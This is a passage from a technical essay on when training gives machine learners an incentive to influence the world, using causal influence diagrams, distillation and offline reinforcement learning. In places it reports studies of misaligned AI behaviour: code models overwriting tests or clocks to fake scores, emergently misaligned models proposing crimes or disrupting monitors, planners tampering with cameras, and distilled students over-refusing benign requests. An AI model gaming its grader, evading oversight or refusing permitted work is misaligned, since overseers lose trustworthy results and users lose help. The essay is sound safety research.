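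The missing term matters here too. If a policy disagrees with the expert 1% of the time on the motorway and 10% of the time in town, and spends half its time in each, its average disagreement is 5.5%. DAgger lowers this average by correcting the errors in town. A gradient that also accounted for the policy's effect on which states it reaches could lower the average to 1% by training the policy to stay on the motorway.

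In a simulator, steering away from the town would only spoil the training. On a real road, the car would physically avoid the town, since its steering affects the world whether or not training gives credit for the effect. DAgger with a real car has policy-dependent data and influences the world, but its training gives no credit for that influence.

### Distilling a language model on its own text

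Distillation trains a small language model, the student, to copy a larger one, the teacher. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each from a probability distribution that depends on the text so far. Older methods train the student on a fixed set of texts, so they have the same weakness as copying an expert driver. Once the student writes an odd word, it has to continue text unlike its training data.

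*On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues, 2023) borrows the remedy from Ross and colleagues. The student writes a text, the teacher supplies next-token probabilities at every position, and the student learns to match them. Agarwal and colleagues don't pass the gradient through the student's sampling, which they say keeps training stable and computationally efficient. They tested students of 77 million to 800 million parameters with a teacher of about 3 billion. Averaged over the student sizes, the improvement over the starting student was 2.1 times that of the older methods on summarization, 1.7 times on translation and 1.9 times on arithmetic. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) describes essentially the same method, also without a gradient through the sampling.

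*MiniLLM* (2023) minimizes the reverse KL divergence between whole replies instead of individual tokens. According to *Trust Region On-Policy Distillation* (2026), its gradient takes the form of a policy gradient, with a reward for replies to which the teacher gives high probability. The difference between the two methods is clearest when the divergence is written as a sum over partial replies c:

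$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{whole replies})=\sum_c \pi_\theta(c)\;\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid c)\,\|\,\pi_T(\cdot\mid c)\big)$$

Here π_θ is the student and π_T the teacher. The expression has the form of a return, with partial replies as states. Token-level training with reverse KL changes the student's next-token probabilities but treats π_θ(c) as constant, so it keeps only the action part of the gradient. Sequence-level training also keeps the state part, which credits the student for reaching partial replies after which it agrees with the teacher.

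Strauss, Fowl and Razin (2026) prove in *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?* that, for each token, sequence-level training acts as if the teacher's probabilities had been multiplied by exp(−D) and rescaled to sum to 1, where D is the remaining divergence after that token. They call this a future agreement bias. Suppose the teacher starts a helpful answer 80% of the time and a refusal 20% of the time. Refusals are short and formulaic, so D might be 0.1 after the start of a refusal and 3 after the start of a helpful answer. The products are 0.181 for refusing and 0.040 for helping, so training pushes the student towards refusing 82% of the time.

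If the student learns to copy the helpful answers too, both divergences fall to zero and the target returns to 20%. The teacher's distribution is still the only minimum. But a student that rarely starts a helpful answer gets little practice at finishing one, and a student too small to copy such answers will keep refusing too often.

Strauss and colleagues analysed how long the recovery takes in a task that requires L correct left-or-right choices. The teacher almost always chooses correctly, but after a wrong first choice it picks at random. The student starts by picking at random everywhere, so it already matches the teacher after a wrong first choice. For long enough tasks, a single sequence-level update puts nearly all the probability on the wrong first choice, and the time to recover grows exponentially with L². Token-level training needs roughly L ln L updates and never makes the first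 choice worse. A transformer trained on 15 choices behaved the same way.

They also trained a 1.7-billion-parameter student on 6,000 requests, half harmful and half benign. Its 8-billion-parameter teacher refused 17.5% of the benign requests. After sequence-level training, the student refused nearly all of them, while token-level training moved its refusal rate towards the teacher's. A second pair of models, from a different family, gave similar results. The bias can help when an opening that is easy to copy also leads to correct answers, because sequence-level training can then solve the task sooner.

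The teacher's parameters are fixed, but its predictions depend on the text the student has written. Strauss and colleagues use this dependence to explain why sequence-level training sometimes produces repetitive text. Language models tend to continue a repetition, so a student that repeats itself makes the teacher's predictions easy to match. The student is similar to the forecaster that lowers its loss by making the outcome more predictable, except that the outcome here is a frozen model's next word.

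### Bandits and single replies

In a contextual bandit, the learner sees a situation, chooses an action and receives a reward for that action alone. The next situation doesn't depend on the choice. A website that picks one of two headlines for each new visitor is a rough example.

The log still depends heavily on the learner. Suppose 5% of visitors click on headline A and 8% click on headline B. If the program shows B to ten people, there is a 43% chance that none of them clicks. If that happens and the program always shows the headline with the better record, it will show A from then on, and its log will never contain the evidence that B is better. Bandit learners therefore need to explore. But the state part of the gradient is zero, because the choice of headline doesn't change who arrives next. If visitors return and an annoying headline keeps some away, the website is no longer a true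 bandit and the state part isn't zero.

Much reinforcement learning on language models is also a bandit problem. A developer draws a prompt from a fixed list, the model writes one reply, and a grader scores it. The reply doesn't affect which prompts are drawn later, so the state part over prompts is zero, as with any bandit.

Within a reply, the state part need not be zero. Suppose a model can begin its reply to a maths question either by working through the problem, which leads to a correct answer 90% of the time, or by guessing, which does so 40% of the time. The expected return rises by 0.5 per unit increase in the probability of starting with the working. If each token is an action and the text so far is the state, the first tokens earn no reward themselves, and this 0.5 falls in the state part. If the whole reply is a single action, it falls in the action part. The update is the same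 in both cases, because the log-probability of a reply is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens.

Such training can teach a model to plan ahead, since early text is credited for the later text it makes possible. But the planning concerns the model's own text, and nothing that happens after the text is scored affects the credit. Developers often add a reverse KL penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point, as Agarwal and colleagues note. Maximising reward with this penalty is known to be equivalent to matching a fixed distribution, as in the inference methods above.

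### Whether pleasing a rater counts as influence

Jaeger and Geiger describe reinforcement learning from human feedback as a task in which people rank a model's replies and training maximises the ranking. These people are part of the outside world, so it is debatable whether this training is as self-contained as a maths exercise.

Suppose raters approve 80% of correct answers that admit some doubt and 90% of wrong answers that sound confident. Training will favour the confident wrong answers, which score better because they leave the rater with a false belief. Changing what a person believes is an effect on the world, so by this argument single-turn training already rewards influence.

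The counterargument is that what a rater believes afterwards doesn't affect training. The next prompt comes from the same list, and the raters apply the same standards to it. They therefore act as a fixed but flawed rule for turning text into scores. This view is supported by the fact that developers can replace the raters with a frozen model trained on earlier ratings. If that model has learned the raters' preference for confident answers, training will favour the same wrong answers without changing anyone's mind.

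Both arguments are right, but about different effects. Single-turn training with live raters credits a reply for any immediate change in the rater that raises the score. Myopic training would still give this credit, because the rater's belief changes before the score arrives. But a reply earns no credit for making the same rater more lenient next month. That would require training that passes later scores back to earlier replies, as training on longer conversations can. Using frozen graders removes the person from the training run, but the trained model can still do harm, because people will read its confident wrong answers once it is in use.

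### When a task is sealed

The methods in this section avoid giving the learner an incentive to influence the outside world only if it can't change what determines its score. In posterior inference, this is the model that generated the evidence. In distillation, it is the teacher's parameters. When a language model writes code, it is the grader and the sandbox, the isolated environment where the code runs.

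Jaeger and Geiger mention the running time of code as a reward that is easy to measure but impossible to differentiate. Suppose a model earns more reward the faster its program passes a set of tests. The model can cut the time from five seconds to two with a better algorithm. If its code can also change the clock or overwrite the tests, the model can report a time of zero without solving the problem. If the code can reach the network, other people's computers may also affect the score.

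The training rule is the same in all these cases because the policy gradient formula doesn't include the probabilities of the sandbox's responses. A developer can't tell from the loss or the episode length whether the clock is writable, and has to examine the sandbox to find out. Even a sandbox that contains a weak model may have a flaw that a stronger model finds.

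## Fixed data that still produces consequence-seeking behaviour

A learner can also seek consequences when its training data never change. Suppose a hospital wants a program that recommends treatments and has ten years of treatment records. A half-trained program can't safely experiment on patients, so it has to learn from the records alone, which is called offline reinforcement learning. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) explain in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* that the goal is still the return the new policy would get in use, but the learner can't collect more data.

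The records don't change with the learner's parameters, so they are not policy-dependent data. The hospital's program can still have an incentive to influence the world, because its training credits a treatment for every later effect that can be estimated from the records.

### Estimating a policy that has never run

Take the delivery robot at the junction again, where steering leads to a return of 1 and driving straight on to a return of 0.2. Its log comes from an old policy that steered on 10% of trips. One way to estimate the return of a new policy is to weight each logged trip by how much more or less likely its actions are under the new policy π than under the old policy π_b:

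$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_b}\left[\left(\prod_t\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t\mid s_t)}\right)R(\tau)\right]$$

The transition probabilities cancel because both policies face the same roads. If the new policy steers 90% of the time, each logged trip with steering gets a weight of 9 and each trip without steering gets 1/9. The weighted average return is 0.1 × 9 × 1 + 0.9 × (1/9) × 0.2 = 0.92, which is the new policy's true return.

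The slope of this estimate with respect to p, the new policy's probability of steering, is +0.8, the same as when the robot collects its own trips. The log stays fixed, but the weights depend on p, so the gradient again includes the effect of p on which states the robot reaches. The side road appears in 10% of the logged trips, but the weights make it count as if it appeared in 90%.

The weights become unreliable when the two policies differ over many steps. Suppose a trip has ten such junctions. The new policy steers at all ten on 35% of its trips, and the old one does so on one trip in ten billion. The log will almost certainly contain no such trip, and if it does, that trip gets a weight of about 3.5 billion. Levine and colleagues also describe methods that avoid multiplying weights over many steps by directly estimating how much more often the new policy visits each state, but these still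 fail when the policies differ too much.

The other main approach learns action values. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual training target for the value of an action:

$$y=r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$$

The backup uses the reward r and the next state s′ from the log, but it takes the maximum over the estimated values of all actions in s′, including actions the old policy never took there. Repeating the backup carries the value of the side road back to the junction, so the estimated value of steering there includes the rewards that follow, even though no new trips were made.

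Training evaluates Q only in states from the log, as Levine and colleagues point out, but it also evaluates actions outside the log, where no data correct a wrong value. Taking the maximum then tends to select values that are too high. Suppose a state has ten untried actions, all worthless, and the network's estimates of them have random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate will be about 1.54 on average. If this happens at every step and γ is 0.9, the overestimate builds up to about 14. An online learner would try the overrated action, earn nothing and lower its estimate. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the simplest offline method of this kind works well when the log covers most states and actions, and gets worse as the gaps grow.

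*OPRIDE* (2026) measures the problem with a coefficient based on the critic's residual, or Bellman error. For each value function the program could learn, it divides the average squared residual over a chosen distribution, such as the states and actions the new policy visits, by the average over the log. The coefficient is the largest of these ratios. If one of these value functions is wrong only on the side road, the coefficient is at least 9, because the new policy visits that road nine times as often as the old one. A value function that fits the log well can therefore have an average squared residual nine times as large where the robot will actually drive.

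Sparse data cause mistakes even when every logged action is correct. For a program that copies those actions with a 1% error rate over 100 steps, the best general bound on the expected number of mistakes grows with the square of the episode length and reaches 100, or one per step. If an expert labels the states the program itself reaches, as in DAgger, the bound grows in proportion to the length and is about one mistake.

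Practical methods usually keep the new policy close to the old one or give less weight to value estimates that the log doesn't support. This limits how much the program can improve, since the old policy may be poor. Even so, Levine and colleagues describe QT-Opt, a system that learned effective grasping with a robot arm from about 500,000 logged attempts, although further practice on the robot improved it considerably.

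The same could happen with the recommender that Krueger and colleagues describe. Suppose a company trains it offline on last year's log, with a return that counts how predictable clicks are over the following months. If some hard-to-predict users left after a run of annoying recommendations, the log contains evidence that driving such users away raises the return. Training can reveal this incentive even if the new policy has never driven anyone away. If the company then deploys the policy and trains the next version on the resulting log, the data again depend on the learner from one round to the next.

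### Asking a predictor for a high return

Some methods don't use value estimates. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, trained a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, to predict the next action in logged episodes from past states and actions and a desired return. During training, the desired return is the return the episode went on to achieve. At deployment, someone enters a high number and the program takes the predicted action. Chen and colleagues report that this matched or beat leading offline methods on Atari games and other standard tasks. *RvS* (2021) places many such methods in a common framework, in which the desired outcome can also be a goal to reach or an average future reward. When the desired outcome is a return, the method is called return-conditioned supervised learning.

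Its loss is the ordinary one for predicting the next word, applied to actions. The loss is strictly proper, the episodes are fixed, and training doesn't favour a high return over a low one. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, work out what the model learns with unlimited data. If β is the policy that produced the log and g is the requested return, then

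$$\pi(a\mid s,g)=\beta(a\mid s)\,\frac{P(g\mid s,a)}{P(g\mid s)}$$

The fraction raises the probability of actions that led to the requested return more often than average. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes it as a form of importance weighting.

Suppose a gamble pays 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise 0, a safe action always pays 5, and the log contains both equally often. A return of 10 occurs in 5% of the episodes, all of them gambles. By Bayes' rule, the probability of gambling given a return of 10 is 0.5 × 0.1/0.05 = 1.

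| Requested return | Share of the log | Probability of gambling | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 100% | 1 |
| 5 | 50% | 0% | 5 |
| 0 | 45% | 100% | 1 |

Asking the model for the best result or the worst result produces the same behaviour. The model's prediction is correct, because everyone in the log who earned 10 had gambled. But the model gives the probability of an action given the outcome, whereas a good decision needs the probability of the outcome given the action. The system therefore makes a poor choice even though it chooses by consequences. A method that learned action values would value the gamble at 1 and the safe action at 5, and would choose the safe action.

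A request for 10 tells the model to assume that a win happened, but doesn't make a win more likely. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) gives a similar example. If a predictor has to assume that someone will find buried treasure in Toronto tomorrow, it will infer that the treasure was already there yesterday.

In the gamble, a modest request fixes the problem, but Brandfonbrener and colleagues give a case where no request does. Suppose a good action pays 1 with probability 0.9 and appears in 10% of the log, while a bad action pays 1 with probability 0.1 and appears in the other 90%. Each action therefore produces a return of 1 in 9% of the log's episodes. Given a request for 1, the method picks each action half the time and earns 0.5 on average, while always taking the good action would earn 0.9. They prove that the method finds the best policy if the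 environment is deterministic and the log contains episodes with the best possible return. Even then, in one of their deterministic examples, the number of episodes needed grows as 10 to the power of half the episode length, which is ten billion for 20 steps. Value backups need only enough examples of each single step.

Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, tested a similar gamble with a safe action that always gives a reward of 1. The return-conditioned model averaged −0.02, while CQL, a value-based method, averaged 1.0. They suggest that the problem had gone largely unnoticed because most standard offline benchmarks have little or no randomness. Their method, ESPER, groups episodes so that knowing an episode's group doesn't help predict how the world responded, then labels each episode with its group's average return. In the gamble above, every gambling episode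 would get the label 1, whether it won or lost, so a request for a return of 5 would select the safe action. ESPER averaged 1.0 on their gamble. In Connect Four against a random opponent, it scored 0.99, compared with 0.80 for the return-conditioned model and 0.61 for CQL. Each of these averages comes from three runs.

Return-conditioned models also have difficulty combining good parts of different episodes. Suppose one logged trip takes 10 minutes to a bridge and 15 minutes from there, while another takes 20 minutes and then 10. The fastest combination takes 20 minutes, but no logged trip took 20, so a plain request gets 25 at best. *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) solves this by updating the request at every step to the best remaining return in the log from the current state. At the bridge, the request becomes 10 minutes,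 and the whole trip takes 20. The problem with luck remains. In the gamble, the best return in the log is 10, so the rule as defined would gamble every time.

*A Probabilistic Perspective on Reinforcement Learning via Supervised Learning* separates two steps in this family of methods. Supervised learning estimates probabilities, and a decision rule then tilts them exponentially. In the gamble, a simple version would multiply the probability of each outcome by e^{ηg}, where a larger η gives more weight to high returns. As η rises from zero, the share of gambling falls from 50% to 37.5%, then climbs towards 100%. The predictor stays the same throughout, but raising η beyond the point where gambling is least frequent only makes the result worse.

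### Selecting the data by reward

Other methods use the reward to select or weight the training examples. In *Reinforcement learning is supervised learning on optimized data* (Eysenbach, Kumar and Gupta, 2020), many reinforcement-learning algorithms become an alternation between finding good data and copying it. For any distribution q over episodes with positive returns,

$$\ln J(\theta)\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim q}\big[\ln R(\tau)\big]-\mathrm{KL}\big(q\,\|\,\pi_\theta\big)$$

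An algorithm can raise the right side in two ways. If it keeps q fixed and changes the policy, only the action log-probabilities change, and the step is ordinary supervised learning on episodes from q. If it keeps the policy fixed and changes q, the step shifts q toward episodes that have high returns and that the current policy could plausibly produce. The best q weights each episode's probability under the policy by its return, so that q(τ) = π(τ)R(τ)/J.

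The supervised step then has a familiar gradient. On data weighted in this way, it is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim q}\big[\nabla\ln\pi_\theta(\tau)\big]=\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_\theta}\big[R(\tau)\,\nabla\ln\pi_\theta(\tau)\big]}{J}=\frac{\nabla J}{J}$$

This is the policy gradient divided by the current expected return. In the gamble, the expected return falls by 4 per unit increase in the probability of gambling. When that probability is one half, the expected return is 3, so the supervised gradient on the weighted data is −4/3. Someone who saw only this step would see a standard loss on fixed examples, but the update differs from the reinforcement learning update only in size.

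Eysenbach and colleagues mention several ways to select data, including reweighting old episodes and keeping the 10% of new episodes with the highest reward. The choice of method greatly affects the resulting policy. The table shows how often a policy that initially gambles 50% of the time does so after repeated rounds of collecting episodes, selecting some and copying them.

| Selection rule | After one round | After two rounds | Eventually |
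|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the best 5% | 100% | 100% | Always gambles |
| Keep the best 10% | 50% | 50% | Never changes |
| Keep the best 20% | 25% | 12.5% | Plays safe |
| Weight by return | 16.7% | 3.8% | Plays safe |

With the strictest rule, every selected episode is a lucky win. The supervised step is the same in all four rows, so the difference between earning 1 and earning 5 comes entirely from the selection. Return-conditioned methods similarly label a lucky win as an example of how to earn 10.

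Reinforcement learning is still hard because good data is difficult to find, even though copying it is simple. Eysenbach and colleagues note that repeated rounds of supervised learning may be less stable than training once on a fixed dataset.

### Copying behaviour that consequences shaped

Sometimes actions were selected for their consequences before the learner's training began. Suppose a supervised learner copies the log of the heating controller that trained on the full return. In the log, the boiler runs at 17°C, so the copy runs it too, which incurs a small immediate loss but makes the room warmer later. The copy's gradient has only a fixed-data term, but the original controller's training gave it credit for later temperatures, and that credit shaped the actions in the log.

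If a faulty repair made the boiler cool the room, the original program would, with further training in the house, learn to leave the boiler off, while the copy, retrained on the old log, would keep running it.

Language models train on text by people who had goals, and increasingly on text by other AI systems. Hubinger and colleagues argue that a pure predictor would take actions such as seizing computing power only if it were predicting an agent that would. They assume that the predictor is myopic, so it doesn't shape early outputs to make later ones easier to predict. Under that assumption, the risk comes from the agents the model imitates, so some proposals relabel training text.

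Fine-tuning experiments show how much a small set of fixed examples can change a model. Betley and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-4o gave malicious answers to unrelated questions after fine-tuning on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. They called this emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with code and with eight kinds of advice, including health, law and car maintenance. For each kind of advice, they generated 6,000 questions with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers, and trained three models on each set. They asked the models 44 unrelated questions and counted answers that showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts.

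Every set of wrong answers produced misaligned models, and none of the matching correct sets did, which rules out fine-tuning itself as the cause. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong advice. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Safety training beforehand made no meaningful difference.

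Wang and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train o3-mini, a reasoning model, with a grader that rewarded wrong answers in four of the same areas. This also caused broad misalignment, which was stronger in a version of the model without safety training. They suggest that the starting model may matter more in on-policy training, where it writes its own examples. Fixed examples are therefore enough to cause misalignment, but policy-dependent data may affect how strong it becomes.

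Their explanation is that the wrong answers strengthen features inside the model that correspond to unpleasant characters. Pushing the original GPT-4o's internal activity towards one such feature, which they call a toxic persona, made the model misaligned, and pushing a misaligned model away from it suppressed the misalignment. Further training on 200 harmless examples was enough to fully suppress the misalignment caused by the insecure-code training.

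In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026), emergent misalignment is broad but uneven across questions. A model's internal activity on the test questions before fine-tuning could help predict its scores afterwards, so much of the result seems to come from what the model had already learned. Other learning schedules produced no strong runs that were better aligned at a similar or lower training loss.

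The effect is also easy to dilute. *Activation Oracles* (2025) reports on six models fine-tuned on risky financial advice, extreme sports or bad medical advice, with ordinary chat replacing half of the training data. Only one model showed significant misalignment, at 18% (±8 points).

It is less clear that these models seek consequences. A model that recommends a bank robbery has taken on a bad character, but it hasn't necessarily chosen between answers by comparing their effects. Wang and colleagues' test measures what the answers contain and wouldn't detect a model that was trying to raise its score. When they studied reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in the scoring, on real coding tasks, they found more deception and sabotage of oversight but no broad misalignment.

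*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) combines the two kinds of training. Reinforcement learning in an environment that allowed reward hacking made models more misaligned. Supervised training on synthetic documents was meant to stop the misalignment from spreading but failed, even though behavioural tests suggested that the models had absorbed the intended belief. The documents also raised misalignment before reinforcement learning began, mainly on a test of whether models disrupt a monitor. Inoculation prompting, which rewords the training prompts, did reduce the misalignment.

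### When someone acts on a classifier's outputs

Suppose a classifier rates chess moves as strong or weak. It trains on a fixed set of positions, and its loss depends only on how well its ratings match an expert's. A few lines of code can list the legal moves, run the classifier on them and play the strongest. The combined program plays to win, although the classifier has not changed. Critics of purely predictive AI use examples like this to argue that a system can be a predictor or an agent depending on how people use its outputs.

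I think the objection is right about the behaviour of the whole system, but the classifier's ratings don't depend on how anyone uses them, provided that its training never includes the results of the games it plays. If someone changes the code to play the move rated weakest, the system plays to lose, and the ratings stay the same. A program trained by policy gradient on wins would, with more training after the same change, learn to prefer weak moves so that the code would play strong ones.

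This difference gives limited protection when the code searches over many plans. Hubinger and colleagues discuss a planner that always picks the action whose predicted camera footage shows the most happy people. It could easily choose an action after which people only look happy on camera. Suppose one plan in a thousand tampers with the cameras and therefore gets a perfect predicted score. A search over ten plans has a 1% chance of including such a plan, and a search over a thousand has a 63% chance. The search creates the pressure to tamper, even if the predictor is accurate about every frame and does not favour any plan. The maximum over untried actions selects overestimated values for the same reason.

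Consequence-seeking behaviour therefore does not require policy-dependent training data. In the copied heating controller, the behaviour comes from the process that produced the data. In the chess program and the return-conditioned model, much of it comes from the code that turns the predictor's ratings into moves or a requested return into an action. Offline reinforcement learning is a harder case for the thesis because the training itself credits the policy for effects on the world, using estimates of what would happen if the policy ran. A developer who wants to rule out such credit has to check how training computes its targets and weights, even if the dataset never changes.

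## Causal diagrams as a test for an incentive to influence

The source of a learner's data is a poor guide to whether it has an incentive to influence the world. A robot that learns from a fixed log can be rewarded for where its actions lead, while a network that samples its own guesses about a broken boiler is not rewarded for any effect outside the computer. A causal influence diagram is a better guide because its arrows show whether the learner's output changes some part of the world and whether that part then changes the score.

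### The path criterion

A causal influence diagram has three kinds of node. A decision node is something the learner chooses, such as a forecast or a turn of the wheel. A utility node is a quantity that training tries to maximize, so a loss enters with a minus sign. Chance nodes cover the rest of the world, such as the weather or the road ahead. An arrow from one node to another means that the first directly affects the second, and an arrow into a decision means that the learner knows that value when it chooses. The arrows can't form a loop. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) applies this notation to the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows.

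Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use these diagrams to define an instrumental control incentive. Take the learner's best decision and a variable X. Now suppose X came out as it would have under a different decision d, while the actual decision still applied everywhere else. If the expected utility changes, the learner has an instrumental control incentive on X. In symbols, for every optimal policy π*,

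$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[U_{X_d}\mid o\big]\neq\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[U\mid o\big]$$

where o is what the learner observes before it decides and U with the subscript X_d is the utility after this replacement.

The delivery robot earns the highest return, 1, by steering onto the side road at the junction. Driving straight leads to a dead end. If the robot steered but still ended up at the dead end, it would earn 0. The robot has a control incentive on the road it reaches because changing that road changes its return.

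An analyst doesn't need these numbers to see whether such an incentive is possible. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram with a single decision D allows a control incentive on X exactly when it contains a directed path

$$D\to\cdots\to X\to\cdots\to U$$

The restriction to one decision is less limiting than it sounds, because the analyst can treat the choice of a whole policy as one decision, or fix the policy for later decisions in advance and treat those decisions as part of the environment.

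An agent has an incentive to influence a variable X only if the diagram has a path from its decision to X and on from X to its utility. If the chance of rain is 0.3, the rain forecaster's expected loss is at least 0.21. If the forecaster could stop the rain and forecast 0, its loss would be zero, so control over the weather would be valuable to it. But no arrow runs from the forecast to the rain, so the forecaster has no incentive to influence the rain. An earlier criterion, in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019), essentially required only a path from X to the utility, and would have found an incentive here. Carey (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, points out that this definition counted events the agent can't bring about and so overstated its incentives.

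### Four learners

The table applies the criterion to four learners from earlier sections. The bank-run forecaster here is the version trained with the full gradient, including the distribution term.

| Learner | X | Arrows | Control incentive on X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain forecaster | Rain | forecast → loss ← rain | No |
| Bank-run forecaster | Run on the bank | forecast → run → loss | Yes |
| Heating controller, full return | Next temperature | boiler → next temperature → next reward → return | Yes |
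| Heating controller, myopic | Next temperature | next temperature ← boiler → immediate reward | No |

The bank-run forecaster minimizes its expected loss, at 0.054, by forecasting that a run is certain. If readers reacted to that forecast as they would to a forecast of 10%, its expected loss would be 0.90. The heating controller at 17°C does best by running the boiler. If the boiler ran but the room cooled anyway, the next reward would be two points lower. The myopic controller leaves the boiler off, and its immediate reward is the same whatever the room does next.

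Changing the kind of score doesn't change any row. If the rain forecaster received a reward of 1 for each correct call of "rain" or "dry" instead of being scored by squared loss, the forecast would still have no effect on the rain. If the heating controller's loss were the squared gap between the room's temperature and 20°C, the boiler would still affect the temperature, and the temperature would still affect the loss. The form of the score only determines which outcomes the learner gains from.

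*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proves the difference between the last two rows for episodes of any length. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an agent a control incentive on every later state and reward, while the paper's myopic method gives it one only on those of the current step. Myopic training therefore removes only the paths that run through later steps, and the bank-run forecaster would keep its incentive.

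The arrows must describe what training optimises, which may differ from what happens in the world. Suppose the newspaper refits its program every month on last month's outcomes. The forecasts still influence readers, but each fit treats the outcomes as constants, so its diagram is the same as the rain forecaster's, with no arrow from the forecast to the run. Including the distribution term in the gradient restores that arrow.

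The arrows don't show where the training data came from. A robot that learns from an old log by importance weighting has the same diagram as a robot that drives its own trips, provided the importance-weighted estimates are accurate. This counts against the simplest version of the thesis, that policy-dependent data alone create the incentive. It supports a narrower version, that the incentive arises only when the system can affect the world and its training rewards it for doing so.

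### From the deployed model to the process that trained it

A diagram is only useful if the analyst has drawn the right node as the decision. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes an experimental way to identify that node. In its example, a mouse stands between two squares and can go left or right over ice. It reaches the square it intended with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips to the other one. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so a mouse that chooses right finds it 70% of the time.

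The diagram also includes a mechanism node for each ordinary node, representing the rule that produces it. Here the rules are how slippery the ice is, how likely the cheese is to be on the right, and how the mouse decides. An experimenter changes one rule, lets the mouse learn about the change, and checks whether its decision rule changes too. If the cheese is on the left 90% of the time, going right succeeds only 30% of the time, and the mouse switches. It also switches if, instead, the ice starts to send it the wrong way 75% of the time.

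A further test distinguishes what the mouse values from what it uses to get it. The experimenter makes the cheese independent of the mouse's position and then changes the ice again. The mouse no longer adapts, so its position was only a means of getting cheese. The cheese is the utility because it has no further effects in the diagram to disconnect.

Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A rock blocking a pipe isn't an agent, because it stays the same when someone widens the pipe. A finished thermostat isn't one either, because it would go on switching the heater as before even if the heater started to cool the room. But designers who knew that the heater cooled the room would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Likewise, a reinforcement-learning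 policy usually stops adapting once training ends, but training would produce a different policy if the policy's actions had different effects.

This moves the question about incentives from the deployed model to its training. It also explains why further training would adapt the heating controller to a faulty repair but would not adapt its supervised copy.

The definition is broad enough to include supervised learning. The rain forecaster's forecasts would change if someone retrained it on records from a changed climate or under a different scoring rule, so the training process counts as an agent whose utility is accuracy. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, note that any variable counts as an agent if its utility is constant. They call an agent non-trivial only if its behaviour differs between at least two settings of the other rules, as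 the forecaster's does. Being an agent in this sense doesn't give the forecaster an incentive to affect the weather, which would require a causal path from its forecasts to the weather.

### A diagram that hid an influence

The mechanism nodes exposed a problem in one of the standard examples. Everitt and colleagues discuss a recommender that earns utility from clicks and can raise it by changing users' opinions. They suggest rewarding it for predicted clicks instead, using a separate model of what each user would have clicked given their original opinions. This removes the path from its recommendations to its utility through the user's later opinions.

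Kenton and colleagues object that this depends on how the click model was built. Suppose angry posts make people crave more angry posts. Records of past clicks will then show angry posts doing well, partly because earlier ones had already changed the readers. A model fitted to those records predicts many clicks for angry posts, so the recommender sends them. If people reacted differently to angry posts, the records, the model and the recommender would change. By the test above, the recommender's policy depends on how it influences people, although the original diagram shows no such path.

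Everitt and colleagues had anticipated part of this, writing that the model must predict the original user's clicks without the effect of earlier posts, perhaps by learning from posts shown individually. But the same diagram fits both a model that does this and one that doesn't. Kenton and colleagues conclude that analysts can trust the graphical criterion only when the rules that determine all the non-decision nodes are independent of other rules.

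Actor-critic methods raise a different problem for this test. In a one-step version, the critic predicts the reward for each action and is trained to minimize its squared error, while the actor is trained to maximize the critic's prediction for the action it takes. The causal path from the actor's action to its objective runs through the prediction and bypasses the real reward. The critic's prediction affects its own error but, with the actor held fixed, doesn't affect the reward. Neither part has a control incentive on the reward, yet the whole system learns to get it. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, used a case like this to question whether the diagrams are reliable at all.

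Kenton and colleagues reply that the system contains two agents, so a criterion for one agent doesn't apply. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) identifies the same restriction and proposes causal games, diagrams with several decision-makers, to overcome it. Kenton and colleagues also draw a coarser diagram in which actor and critic form a single decision and the reward is the utility. The control incentive reappears in this diagram, but they don't explain why merging the actor and critic is legitimate. Jørgensen and colleagues use causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple model faithfully represents a detailed one, to show that the merged diagram is a valid abstraction.

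This system uses both squared error and reward. If a road crew rerouted the robot's side road, the critic's prediction for steering would fall to 0 with more training, and the actor would then drive straight on. Someone who inspected only the critic's loss would see an ordinary prediction task.

### Removing credit along chosen paths

If a path gives a learner an incentive, a designer can try to remove the credit that flows along it. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, do this for what they call delicate parts of the world. These are parts for which people can't easily write a good reward and which deliberate influence could easily damage, such as a user's political beliefs. The designer chooses a default action ā and computes, usually in a simulator, how the delicate state Z would have developed under it. Training then scores each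 real action a as if Z had developed that way:

$$U_{\text{path}}(a)=U\big(a,\;Z_{\bar a}\big)$$

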